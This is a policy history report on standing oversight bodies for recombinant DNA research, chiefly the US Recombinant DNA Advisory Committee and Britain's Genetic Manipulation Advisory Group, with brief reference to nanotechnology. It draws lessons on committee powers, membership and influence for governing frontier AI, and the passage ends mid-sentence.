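# What standing oversight committees for recombinant DNA and nanotechnology teach AI governance

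## What standing committees do, and the two technologies they were set up for

A standing review body is a permanent committee or office that monitors a technology, unlike a conference or inquiry that meets once, reports and disbands. Governments set up such bodies for recombinant DNA research from 1974 and for nanotechnology from 2000, both before anyone could say how dangerous the work was. Some of these bodies reviewed individual experiments and could attach conditions to public funding. Others could only pass information between agencies and publish plans. This report examines what they achieved and what that implies for a body that would oversee frontier AI.

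Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that companies have built but not released. Unreleased models count because a company can use them internally before outsiders know what they can do.

People who look to history for guidance on AI usually pick one episode, most often the Manhattan Project or the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, argue that several comparisons, though imperfect, teach more than a single one. They conclude from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science that self-policing by researchers is not enough once a technology leaves the laboratory, and that reviews must be repeated because both the technology and its uses keep changing. These conclusions favor a standing body over a single conference, but they don't settle what powers the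 body should have. The committees for recombinant DNA and nanotechnology had very different powers.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make in the laboratory by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. In 1972 researchers at Stanford University found an easy way to do it. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme, and a second enzyme, a ligase, seals the join. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, researchers can put the joined molecule into a bacterium, which then copies the foreign gene as it multiplies. By October 1973 three researchers had done this with frog DNA (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). People in the field were soon talking about using bacteria to make insulin.

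Concern about recombinant DNA began before the technique worked. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz on a summer course, feared that the modified bacterium might spread among people and give them cancer. That June he drafted a letter calling the dangers of such work "immense", but he never sent it. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) later printed the letter. Berg at first saw no real danger. Neither had data on what such a bacterium would do in a human gut, and the laboratory habits of the time offered little protection if Pollack was right. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that researchers handled viruses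 on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with a plug of cotton between the culture and their lips.

### Engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are materials that people design at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre. The US government's definition, set out in the National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology*, also requires that the small size give the material new properties and that people be able to control matter at that scale. Manufacturers put nanoscale silver into clothing because it kills microbes, and cerium oxide particles into motor fuel as a catalyst. These new properties also make the hazards hard to predict, because a substance that is harmless in bulk may behave differently in the body as a very fine particle. One early worry was that workers would breathe in such particles. The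 National Academies said that safety research should begin with people in research and manufacturing, because they encounter nanomaterials first.

Recombinant DNA came under scrutiny at an earlier stage than nanotechnology did. Pollack could object to one experiment in one laboratory before anybody had done it. By April 2008, three years after the US government chartered a working group on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, 609 consumer products with nanomaterials were already on sale, by one count. Nanomaterials also have little in common besides their size, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

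### Five kinds of authority

The word "oversight" covers powers of very unequal strength. A committee can hold one of these five or several at once.

- To advise is to make recommendations that an official is free to ignore. The charter on the NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee* page let that committee, NExTRAC for short, make recommendations to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, and do nothing more.
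- To set funding conditions is to write rules that bind only those who accept money from the body behind the rules. The NIH Guidelines of 1976, a set of safety rules for recombinant DNA work, bound researchers with NIH funding.
- To permit or forbid is to decide whether a particular project may go ahead at all. Since 1997 the Food and Drug Administration alone has approved or refused plans for gene therapy trials, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).
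- To demand information is to require data that a researcher might prefer to keep. In 1988 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised the NIH director from 1974 to 2019, pressed reluctant investigators for safety data on the first clinical study that it approved.
- To coordinate agencies is to help them share information and agree on priorities without power over any of them. The nanotechnology working group, known as NEHI, had no authority over its member agencies and no budget of its own.

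In practice these powers reinforce one another. A request for data carries more weight when the committee making it can also hold up the project, as the RAC could in 1988. Advice works almost like a rule when the official who receives it usually follows it and controls the money. The RAC formally advised the NIH director, who made the decisions, and the NIH paid for the research. NEHI had no such official behind it, so it could identify the safety research it thought necessary but had to rely on a member agency to pay for it.

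### What US law asks of an advisory committee

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*, some members thought advisory committees had multiplied, duplicated one another's work and shut the public out. The act applies to groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice. By 2015 there were 1,009 such groups, with about 72,200 members, most of whom helped judge grant applications.

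The main duties are in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023):

- Before a committee may meet, someone must file a charter for it. The charter gives the committee's purpose, its duties, its yearly cost and the official who will receive its advice.
- Meetings are open to the public, and anyone interested may attend or submit a statement.
- The committee keeps detailed minutes, and the public may inspect its reports, drafts and working papers.
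- Membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view that it represents.
- The committee expires after two years unless the president or the responsible official renews it, or Congress has fixed a different term by statute.

Unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise, such a committee can only advise, and a federal official must make every decision. A designated federal employee must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may adjourn it.

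The government rewrote the detailed regulations in December 2025. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), an agency must normally announce a meeting at least seven days ahead. To create or renew a committee that no statute or presidential order requires, the agency must also publish a written argument that the committee is essential and that no other source inside government could supply the advice. For a renewal, the argument must include what the committee has accomplished.

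Under the two-year limit, a standing committee continues only if its charter keeps being renewed. One that lasts from 1974 to 2019, as the RAC did, needs more than twenty renewals, and an official can end it by letting the charter expire. Even a new charter doesn't guarantee two years of work. The NIH filed NExTRAC's last charter in September 2025, and its members later learned at a meeting with the NIH director that they would not meet again, according to a news story that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted.

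An agency head may close a committee meeting, giving written reasons, when members have to discuss classified information, confidential material in grant applications or private facts about individuals. The act does not apply to committees made up wholly of federal employees. This exempts the interagency groups that coordinate American nanotechnology policy, so unlike the RAC, they have not had to hold open meetings or be renewed every two years.

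Agencies have complained that this paperwork is slow and expensive, and some scholars think that members speak less frankly in front of an audience. Recent events suggest that the act also does little to protect committees from being closed. *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis reprinted in *Scientific American*, counted more than 100 science advisory committees that the Trump administration ended in 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, closed 77 that year, compared with two in fiscal 2024. Its open committee meetings fell to 91, from a yearly average of 255 over the previous decade.

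The procedural rules have held up better, at least where somebody sued. In January 2026 a court ruled against the Department of Energy for assembling a panel of five climate sceptics without following the act and letting it work in secret. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked new appointments to the government's vaccine committee because they probably broke the requirement of balance.

### Three questions about influence

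A committee can meet for decades, in public and with careful minutes, and change nothing. Judging its influence means asking whether the rules changed, whether laboratories changed their behaviour, and whether they would have done so anyway.

Rules are the easiest to check because agencies publish them, but a new rule may owe little to the committee that handled it. The NIH Guidelines, as Aidinoff and Kaiser point out, drew heavily on what the scientists at Asilomar had already recommended, so not all of their content came from the committee. The NIH added leverage over researchers through their grants, and a permanent committee could keep revising the rules after the conference ended.

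Behaviour is harder to observe. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, and Yi finds little evidence that anyone regulated the technology effectively in those commercially driven races. This breach shows that the rules could fail under competitive pressure, but not how many other laboratories bought safety cabinets, moved an experiment to a better-equipped room or dropped it. Finding that out requires surveys, inspection records or the recollections of people who worked there, and such evidence is patchy for both technologies.

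Admirers of a committee tend to skip the third question, but the early history of recombinant DNA shows why it matters. Berg suspended the SV40 work in the winter of 1971. In 1972 Mertz made the joined molecules and then sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. By Mertz's account, most scientists who worked with viruses gave up pipetting by mouth in these years and began to build safer laboratories. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. The NIH didn't create its committee until that October, so the committee can't be credited with any of this earlier caution.

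Caution might not have lasted without a committee. Berg's restraint gave Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer an opportunity to develop gene cloning with non-viral DNA. Some scientists resented the burden of precautions from the start. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that even if five or ten people died, that loss might be small compared with the lives that cancer research would save. Voluntary restraint had also failed before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, but some refused and he had no means to compel them.

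In a later case, two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air, and 40 virologists then agreed to a 60-day pause while better safety protocols were worked out. By 2014 another group had built a dangerous new virus from bird flu sequences. Pollack and Cobb blame this on the lack of any overall authority to decide whether such research is safe and needed. They may well be right, but the episode shows only that a short pause did not bring lasting restraint, not whether a committee would have stopped or approved the later work.

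Nobody ran a controlled experiment on any of these committees, so the evidence has to come from rougher comparisons. These could be between the same laboratories before and after a rule, between Britain and the United States, or between researchers who were bound by a rule and researchers who were not. For recombinant DNA, the last comparison is the most promising, because the NIH's rules were a condition of its funding and the new biotechnology companies could work without that funding.

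## The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and its laboratory rules, 1974–1983

### A pause, then a committee

The RAC grew out of a request from the scientists it would oversee. In the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer told a research conference how easily a new enzyme let researchers join pieces of DNA. Participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes a split in the group. David Baltimore and Richard Roblin were ready to ask for a halt to a wide range of experiments, while others felt that any moratorium would infringe scientists' right to design their own work.

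*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the public letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974), was a compromise. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, and the second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. They asked researchers who planned to clone ordinary animal genes only to weigh their plans carefully. They conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk. They also asked the NIH director to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules spreading and write guidelines for researchers.

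Scientists universally observed the pause even though nobody had the power to enforce it worldwide, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. One company that shipped enzymes to NIH biochemist Maxine Singer's laboratory enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council, a public funder, essentially banned the work. Scientists probably complied more readily because the pause covered few experiments and everyone expected a meeting within months to decide how to end it.

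The NIH created the RAC on 7 October 1974. The committee did not meet until that conference was over.

### What the scientists settled at Asilomar

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The discussion nearly stalled because nobody could measure the risks. Berg later recalled that it moved forward when someone proposed sorting experiments by estimated risk and requiring stricter precautions for riskier ones. This gave the participants an alternative to allowing or banning everything. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, suggested using bacteria and plasmids bred not to survive outside the laboratory. The lawyers added pressure by explaining that scientists could be personally liable for an accident.

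*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under four grades of containment, with precautions that would start strict and change as knowledge improved. It also recommended that nobody yet clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. The organisers had been wary of promising a vote, but Brenner forced one. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the final document.

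### Sixteen months of drafting

The RAC held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately afterwards and proposed that the NIH adopt the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules. The NIH agreed. A subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote a first draft of permanent rules, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Many biologists thought the revised draft was weaker than the Asilomar recommendations. Berg objected, and 48 scientists signed a joint protest. A second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, prepared another version. That December, in La Jolla, California, the members compared all three versions line by line and voted on each item.

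Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in July 1975, insisted on a public hearing before issuing any guidelines. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that many people resented this because the NIH had always been free to issue guidelines without one. He wanted to lower the tension and be able to defend the decision against the criticism he was sure would come. In February 1976, a second advisory panel, whose members included a federal judge, a consumer advocate, two ethicists and two college students, spent two days on the draft guidelines in open session.

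Fredrickson sent some of the objections back to the RAC and then made the decisions himself. The committee voted 8 to 4 to allow lighter precautions for DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates such as frogs, and he accepted its view. The RAC's draft would have allowed the release of engineered organisms into the environment after enough tests had shown it to be safe, but Fredrickson prohibited all deliberate releases for the time being. He issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they took effect the same day for the NIH's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors (NIH 1976).

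### How the 1976 rules worked

The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) describes the final rules as considerably stricter and more detailed than the Asilomar recommendations. The rules banned some experiments and assigned each of the rest precautions for both the laboratory and the organism.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the banned work. Researchers could not clone DNA from dangerous pathogens such as the smallpox virus, DNA from the more hazardous tumour viruses, or genes for potent toxins, including snake venoms. They also could not make a plant disease more virulent, or make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors, vets or farmers relied on if it did not acquire that resistance naturally. The ten-litre limit from Asilomar remained, although the RAC could make exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

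The precautions for the room were called physical containment and had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches, where people followed standard microbiological practice.
- P2 limited access during experiments and required a safety cabinet for any procedure likely to throw a lot of droplets into the air.
- P3 stood apart from public areas behind airlocks or double doors. Air flowed inward, and all work with open vessels took place in safety cabinets.
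- P4 was an isolated building or zone with sealed walls, changing rooms, showers and treatment for the air and waste that left it.

The precautions for the organism, called biological containment, had three levels. EK1 used ordinary plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA into K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept for decades and that does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 required genetically weakening the bacterium or the carrier until the cloned DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. An EK3 system also had to pass tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Nobody had submitted one by January 1977.

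An experiment's level depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The table gives the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the unsorted fragments.

| Source of the DNA | Containment in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make no potent toxin | P2 with EK2 |
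| Harmless plants and fungi | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

The rules required stricter containment the more closely the source of the DNA was related to humans, for two reasons. A protein resembling a human one, such as a hormone, might do more harm if a bacterium made it inside a person's gut. Tissue from a related animal was also more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. Since no EK3 system existed, researchers could clone unsorted human DNA only in one of the few P4 laboratories.

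The investigator first assessed the hazard and included the assessment in the grant application. A biohazards committee at the university, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, certified that the rooms, procedures and training were adequate. The NIH panel that judged the application's scientific merit then made its own assessment of the hazard. If the panel and the investigator could not agree, the question went to the RAC or to an NIH office set up to administer the rules. NIH staff could release money only for projects that conformed to the rules.

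The RAC therefore reviewed few individual experiments. It handled disputed cases, large cultures and revisions to the rules, and it evaluated each new weakened bacterium before the NIH director certified it. The scientists had preferred to have the NIH make decisions because they did not want colleagues at their own institutions second-guessing their plans. Fredrickson thought this caused delays, since every change to a project under way needed the NIH's prior approval.

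### Cloning the rat insulin gene

Suppose a team in early 1977 wanted to clone the rat insulin gene. The researchers would extract RNA, the working copy of active genes, from rat pancreas cells and copy it back into DNA. The rules treated the work as a shotgun experiment unless the desired piece made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA by weight. Rats fell under "other mammals", so the team needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system. If the DNA was 99 per cent pure and free of harmful genes, the team could lower one of these requirements by a level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After isolating and thoroughly characterising the clone, it could ask the NIH for permission to continue at P2 with EK1.

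The EK2 requirement was probably the harder one to meet. By January 1977 the NIH had certified one weakened virus and one weakened strain, χ1776, for use with either of two plasmids. Fredrickson had warned when he issued the rules that such organisms might barely grow even in the laboratory.

A team at the University of California, San Francisco, ran into this problem in early 1977, when it cloned rat insulin DNA with a plasmid called pBR322. The RAC had endorsed the plasmid, but the NIH director had not yet certified it, so it did not count as part of an EK2 system. The researchers said they had misunderstood its status. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The public learned of the breach that September from a news article in *Science*, after the team had published its result.

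The safety risk was probably small, because the NIH certified pBR322 later that year, but the breach showed a gap in monitoring. The 1976 rules required NIH staff to inspect every P4 laboratory, but P3 laboratories only when staff thought it necessary, and no inspection uncovered the breach in San Francisco. The rules still had some influence on the researchers, who gave up a result while competing with other groups.

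### Why universities obeyed an agency that was not a regulator

The NIH had no statutory power to regulate anyone. It based the Guidelines on sections of the Public Health Service Act that let it conduct and support research, so it enforced them through its funding. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their grants and contracts. Because the NIH makes nearly all its grants to institutions rather than individuals, universities were responsible for what their professors did and had to sign an agreement before receiving the money.

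This gave the NIH great leverage in the 1970s because most of the money for recombinant DNA research was federal. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the government's energy research agency had all said they would apply the same condition to their grantees. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that researchers tended to comply because they knew what they could lose. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission, Fredrickson imposed sanctions on Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

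The NIH called its rules guidelines because regulations would have been harder to change. An agency must normally publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and answer them, and repeat the process for each amendment. An NIH director could in principle revise guidelines whenever the evidence changed. Singer's summary mentions a review at least once a year.

In practice the Guidelines hardly changed for thirty months. Fredrickson blamed the way he and his staff at the NIH had written them, with no procedure for revision and no discretion to make small exceptions. Opponents of the research used these gaps to challenge every proposed change on the ground that the process was improper.

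### Cambridge and Congress

People outside science worried about the limits of making the Guidelines a condition of funding. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, suggested in the press that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. On 23 June, the day the Guidelines came out, the city council held a hearing that ran until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council imposed a three-month moratorium and decided to set up a review board of residents.

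The board contained no molecular biologists. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) mentions a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist among the members. They visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. They recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions. In 1977 the city passed an ordinance that required extra containment and health monitoring. It applied to laboratories in the city regardless of who funded them, which the NIH rules could not do. Several other cities also passed ordinances, most of which added to the NIH rules rather than replacing them.

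Congress considered doing the same for the whole country. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new statute could extend the Guidelines to everybody. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violations. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license and regulate research facilities. Fredrickson counted 12 bills in the Congress of 1977–78, while Distillations gives the number as 16.

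None of the bills passed. Members of Congress disagreed, and scientists lobbied hard against the legislation. Berg told Congress that laws governing the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and drive young people from the field. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill. Joseph Califano, Fredrickson's superior as secretary of health, education and welfare, instead asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to apply the Guidelines to private firms.

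The bills may still have influenced the rules. Walters suspects that Califano's activism and the threat of a new regulator slowed the revision of the Guidelines. The threat also gave scientists a reason to accept the NIH's rules, since the alternatives looked worse.

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The first argument for relaxing the Guidelines rested mostly on what people already knew about *E. coli*. Molecular biologists had written the Guidelines, and Fredrickson later regretted that they had not consulted more experts on infectious disease, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 brought together old and new findings on the bacteria and the plasmids used with them.

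Another argument, from evolution, was that a bacterium carrying foreign DNA should usually lose out to its natural relatives because it spends resources on something it does not need. The NIH calculated that an engineered strain that began as 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its rival would fall to one part in a million after 207 generations, or about eight days. The argument fails where the new gene helps the bacterium, for instance by letting it survive an antibiotic or digest a new food, and the NIH acknowledged both exceptions.

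Experience supported the same conclusion. In an unpublished sequel to the 1974 letter, drafted in February 1978, Berg counted more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and reported no sign of harm to people or the environment. This record is reassuring about common experiments but is much weaker evidence about rare or banned ones. Researchers had also done many of the studies under the precautions that Berg now thought excessive.

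Wallace Rowe, an NIH virologist who sat on the RAC, and Malcolm Martin, also of the NIH, tested directly whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect an animal. This was close to Robert Pollack's original worry about SV40. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. Mice catch it easily and then produce antibodies, so a blood test would detect even a rare infection. The 1976 rules required P4 with EK2 for this kind of work, and the team used a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

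The researchers put the complete DNA of the virus into weakened *E. coli* and fed the live bacteria to mice, none of which became infected. They also injected mice with purified recombinant DNA. A single copy of the viral DNA joined to a plasmid caused no infection, because the join interrupts the closed circle that the virus needs. The viral DNA could infect mice again after an enzyme cut it free from the plasmid. Two copies joined end to end could also infect mice, because the pair contains an unbroken set of viral genes, but far less readily than the virus itself.

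Supporters of relaxation concluded that cloning a tumour virus in bacteria made it much less dangerous. Critics pointed to the doubled DNA and said the experiment had revealed a new route of infection. Both descriptions are accurate, but the low infectivity matters more for setting precautions, because a laboratory that handles the ordinary virus already accepts a larger risk. The test covered only one virus in one animal, and it did not address the other main fear, that a bacterium might make a harmful protein.

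The experiment could easily have been blocked. Opponents sued to stop it in May 1977, and the NIH defended itself with an environmental impact statement that had taken over a year to complete. In March 1978 a court refused to stop the work. The results appeared in 1979, too late to justify the first revision of the Guidelines but in time for the much larger relaxation of 1980.

### The revision of 1978 and what followed

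The RAC began rewriting the rules in January 1977 and finished a draft by September. A two-day hearing in December, more meetings on viruses and plant diseases, and a review by Califano's staff took up the next year. After another hearing in September 1978, Fredrickson's staff worked through 170 letters. The new Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979.

They exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. They also set out a regular process for amending the rules, or abolishing them if they were no longer needed, and began to return responsibility to the universities. Fredrickson thought the extra procedure was a modest burden and left the fiercest critics unable to complain that nobody had consulted the public.

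In return, Califano required a different committee. In July 1976 the RAC had 14 members, and by its published roster only one, the public affairs professor Emmette Redford, came from outside science and medicine. The enlarged committee had 25 seats, about a third for people who were not scientists. The secretary, rather than the NIH director, would appoint the members. The RAC also took over the policy questions that had gone to Fredrickson's second panel, so scientists and outsiders would debate them together.

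The rules loosened quickly for the team working with the rat insulin gene. In 1976 the team needed a P3 laboratory and a specially weakened bacterium. The 1978 revision reduced the requirements for work with *E. coli*, and in January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level. The team could then use ordinary *E. coli* K-12 on an open bench. Walters writes that by about 1982, local institutions had taken over what little oversight of such laboratory work remained.

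In 1980 and 1981 the RAC and Fredrickson faced serious proposals to abolish the committee and turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. The scientists who supported this included some of the organisers of Asilomar. Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, a former congressman who now chaired the RAC, preferred to relax the rules further but keep the committee to advise scientists and reassure the public. Distillations reports that the Guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981. According to Walters, who knew the committee from the inside, that change was only proposed, and Fredrickson and Thornton replaced it with their milder proposal. Walters's account fits the later history better, because the NIH kept the Guidelines as a condition of its grants.

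Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. By the start of 1979, Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that the RAC had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

### Did the scientists ask too narrow a question?

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, and confined the meeting to laboratory accidents and how to prevent them. Critics at the time thought this took for granted that the research should go ahead. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, said on television in 1977 that the real issue was whether anyone should do this work at all.

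A related complaint was about who took part. Berg and his colleagues invited mostly people they knew. They did invite Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, a member of the radical group Science for the People, but when he could not come, they declined to invite the younger member he suggested because they wanted senior scientists. The lawyer Alexander Capron told the conference that it was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", since that was a decision for society. The RAC had the same problem. Hogness had signed the call for a pause, chaired the group that drafted the first rules and worked in the field they governed. The NIH issued the rules and was also the field's main funder.

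J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, has extended the criticism to how people remember Asilomar. He argues that the story of scientists responsibly governing themselves has encouraged later governments to let researchers define which risks matter, and to leave the law and the public to respond afterwards.

Defenders reply that the narrow question of laboratory safety was the one that could be answered. The participants at Asilomar could barely agree in four days on how to grade laboratory hazards, and they were unlikely to have settled the ethics of altering human beings. Baltimore still believes that things would have gone much worse without what they did. Walters calls their caution prudent given what anyone knew in 1975 and thinks it strengthened public trust. Defenders also dispute the charge of secrecy. Journalists attended Asilomar, on condition that they stay to the end before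 filing their stories. The RAC met in public, and Fredrickson published its transcripts in volumes with letters, drafts and bills. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes these volumes as part of his effort to win public support.

The scientists did take the hazard seriously, as their defenders say. They proposed restrictions on their own work before anyone was hurt, and many of them protested that the RAC's first draft was too weak. But their motives were mixed. Some at Asilomar argued for caution because they feared governments would otherwise ban the research, and the same community later fought every bill that would have put someone else in charge.

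The criticism of the membership is stronger, and part of it comes from Fredrickson himself. Because the RAC had too few specialists in infection, it got even the technical question partly wrong and wrote rules for *E. coli* K-12 that were stricter than necessary. In Cambridge, residents studied the evidence for months and reached a position close to the NIH's, which counts against the view that only experts could have handled the matter.

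In November 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published a report on the genetic engineering of human beings, a subject the organisers had excluded. The report suggested, as one option, remaking the RAC to oversee this work. By 1983 the RAC had relaxed most of its laboratory rules and was considering whether to review gene therapy trials individually.

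## Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

Britain was responding to the same public letter and Asilomar conference as the United States, but it set up a different kind of committee. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which lasted from 1976 to 1984, advised on proposed experiments one by one. Its members included trade unionists, managers and members of the public as well as scientists. From August 1978, the law required both companies and universities to tell GMAG about planned experiments.

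### Two working parties

British officials were already worried about laboratory germs when the American letter appeared. In March 1973 a technician fell ill with smallpox after watching an experiment at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Doctors put her on a public ward before anyone recognised the disease, and two people visiting another patient caught it and died. The government appointed a working party on dangerous pathogens. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984), a doctoral thesis, gives this as one reason Britain moved so fast on recombinant DNA. *Nature* printed the letter on 19 July 1974, and a week later the government announced an inquiry under Lord Ashby.

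Ashby's group reported after five months, and one science journal headed its comment on the report "Not Good Enough". The group wanted the moratorium to be "no more than a pause" and recommended a central advisory service and a biological safety officer in each laboratory. It did not explain how to rank experiments by hazard. Most of the experts it heard were scientists who hoped to use the technique. The group mentioned biological weapons but declined to discuss them as outside its remit, although it had been asked to assess "potential hazards".

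A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams of the Public Health Laboratory Service, took evidence more widely, including from trade unions and the Confederation of British Industry. Its 1976 report contained a code of practice with four containment categories. Category II roughly matched the American P3 level and Category IV matched P4. Unlike the American rules, the code banned nothing outright and assigned few experiments to a category in advance. Williams wanted a central committee to assign each proposal to a category on its merits and build case law. This was practical in Britain, where about 45 laboratories were using the technique in 1978. The NIH thought vetting every American experiment centrally would be too cumbersome.

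### Nineteen seats

GMAG had eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists representing laboratory staff, four members representing the public interest, and two representing management. Its chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, directed the CIBA Foundation. Shirley Williams, the education and science secretary, named the first 13 members in December 1976, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament. She left the employees' seats open until she had finished consulting.

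The unions had lobbied for those seats. The Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, whose members worked in laboratories, was used to going to court after accidents and saw a chance to prevent them. Shirley Williams limited the number of specialists because so few British scientists worked in the field that, with a committee full of them, the field would in effect have regulated itself.

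Her department still chose the people who spoke for the public, without publishing any criteria. After two years it asked one of them, the historian of science J. R. Ravetz, to stand down for the sake of "balance and continuity". Ravetz was an active and sometimes critical member who wanted to stay, while two of the other three public interest members wanted to leave. The department was also responsible for promoting scientific research, so it had an interest in how much difficulty the committee caused.

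Britain's Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which consisted only of experts, allows a rough comparison from the same period. In 1976 it sent an inspector to a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. The inspector overlooked the lack of an airlock, a shower and changing facilities because the professor in charge had a reputation for safety. In 1978 the virus infected and killed a photographer at the university. The government later added union members to the committee. It is hard to know whether a union member would have prevented the death, since the failure lay in one inspection, but laboratory staff would have had less reason to defer to the professor. A union also published the confidential report on the outbreak.

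### From voluntary advice to compulsory notification

Laboratories sent GMAG a description of each proposed experiment. GMAG assigned a containment category based on the experiment, the rooms and equipment, and the training of the researchers, technicians and safety officer. The process was voluntary until August 1978. By mid-February 1978, 27 centres, some of them industrial, had submitted 102 proposals. GMAG placed 31 in Category I, 40 in Category II, 27 in Category III and four in Category IV. Many laboratories therefore cooperated before they had to, but these figures don't show how many did not.

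The government used the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 to make notification compulsory. The act had created a Health and Safety Commission to set policy and a Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to inspect workplaces and prosecute employers. The commission's first draft covered any activity "likely to alter" the genetic constitution of an organism. Scientists pointed out that this could include making yoghurt, spraying roses and having children. With GMAG's help, the commission narrowed the definition to the formation of new combinations of heritable material by inserting nucleic acid made outside the cell into a virus, plasmid or other carrier. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* suggests that this may be where the phrase "new combinations" entered the law on genetically modified organisms. It is still used in the Cartagena Protocol, the international agreement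 on moving such organisms between countries.

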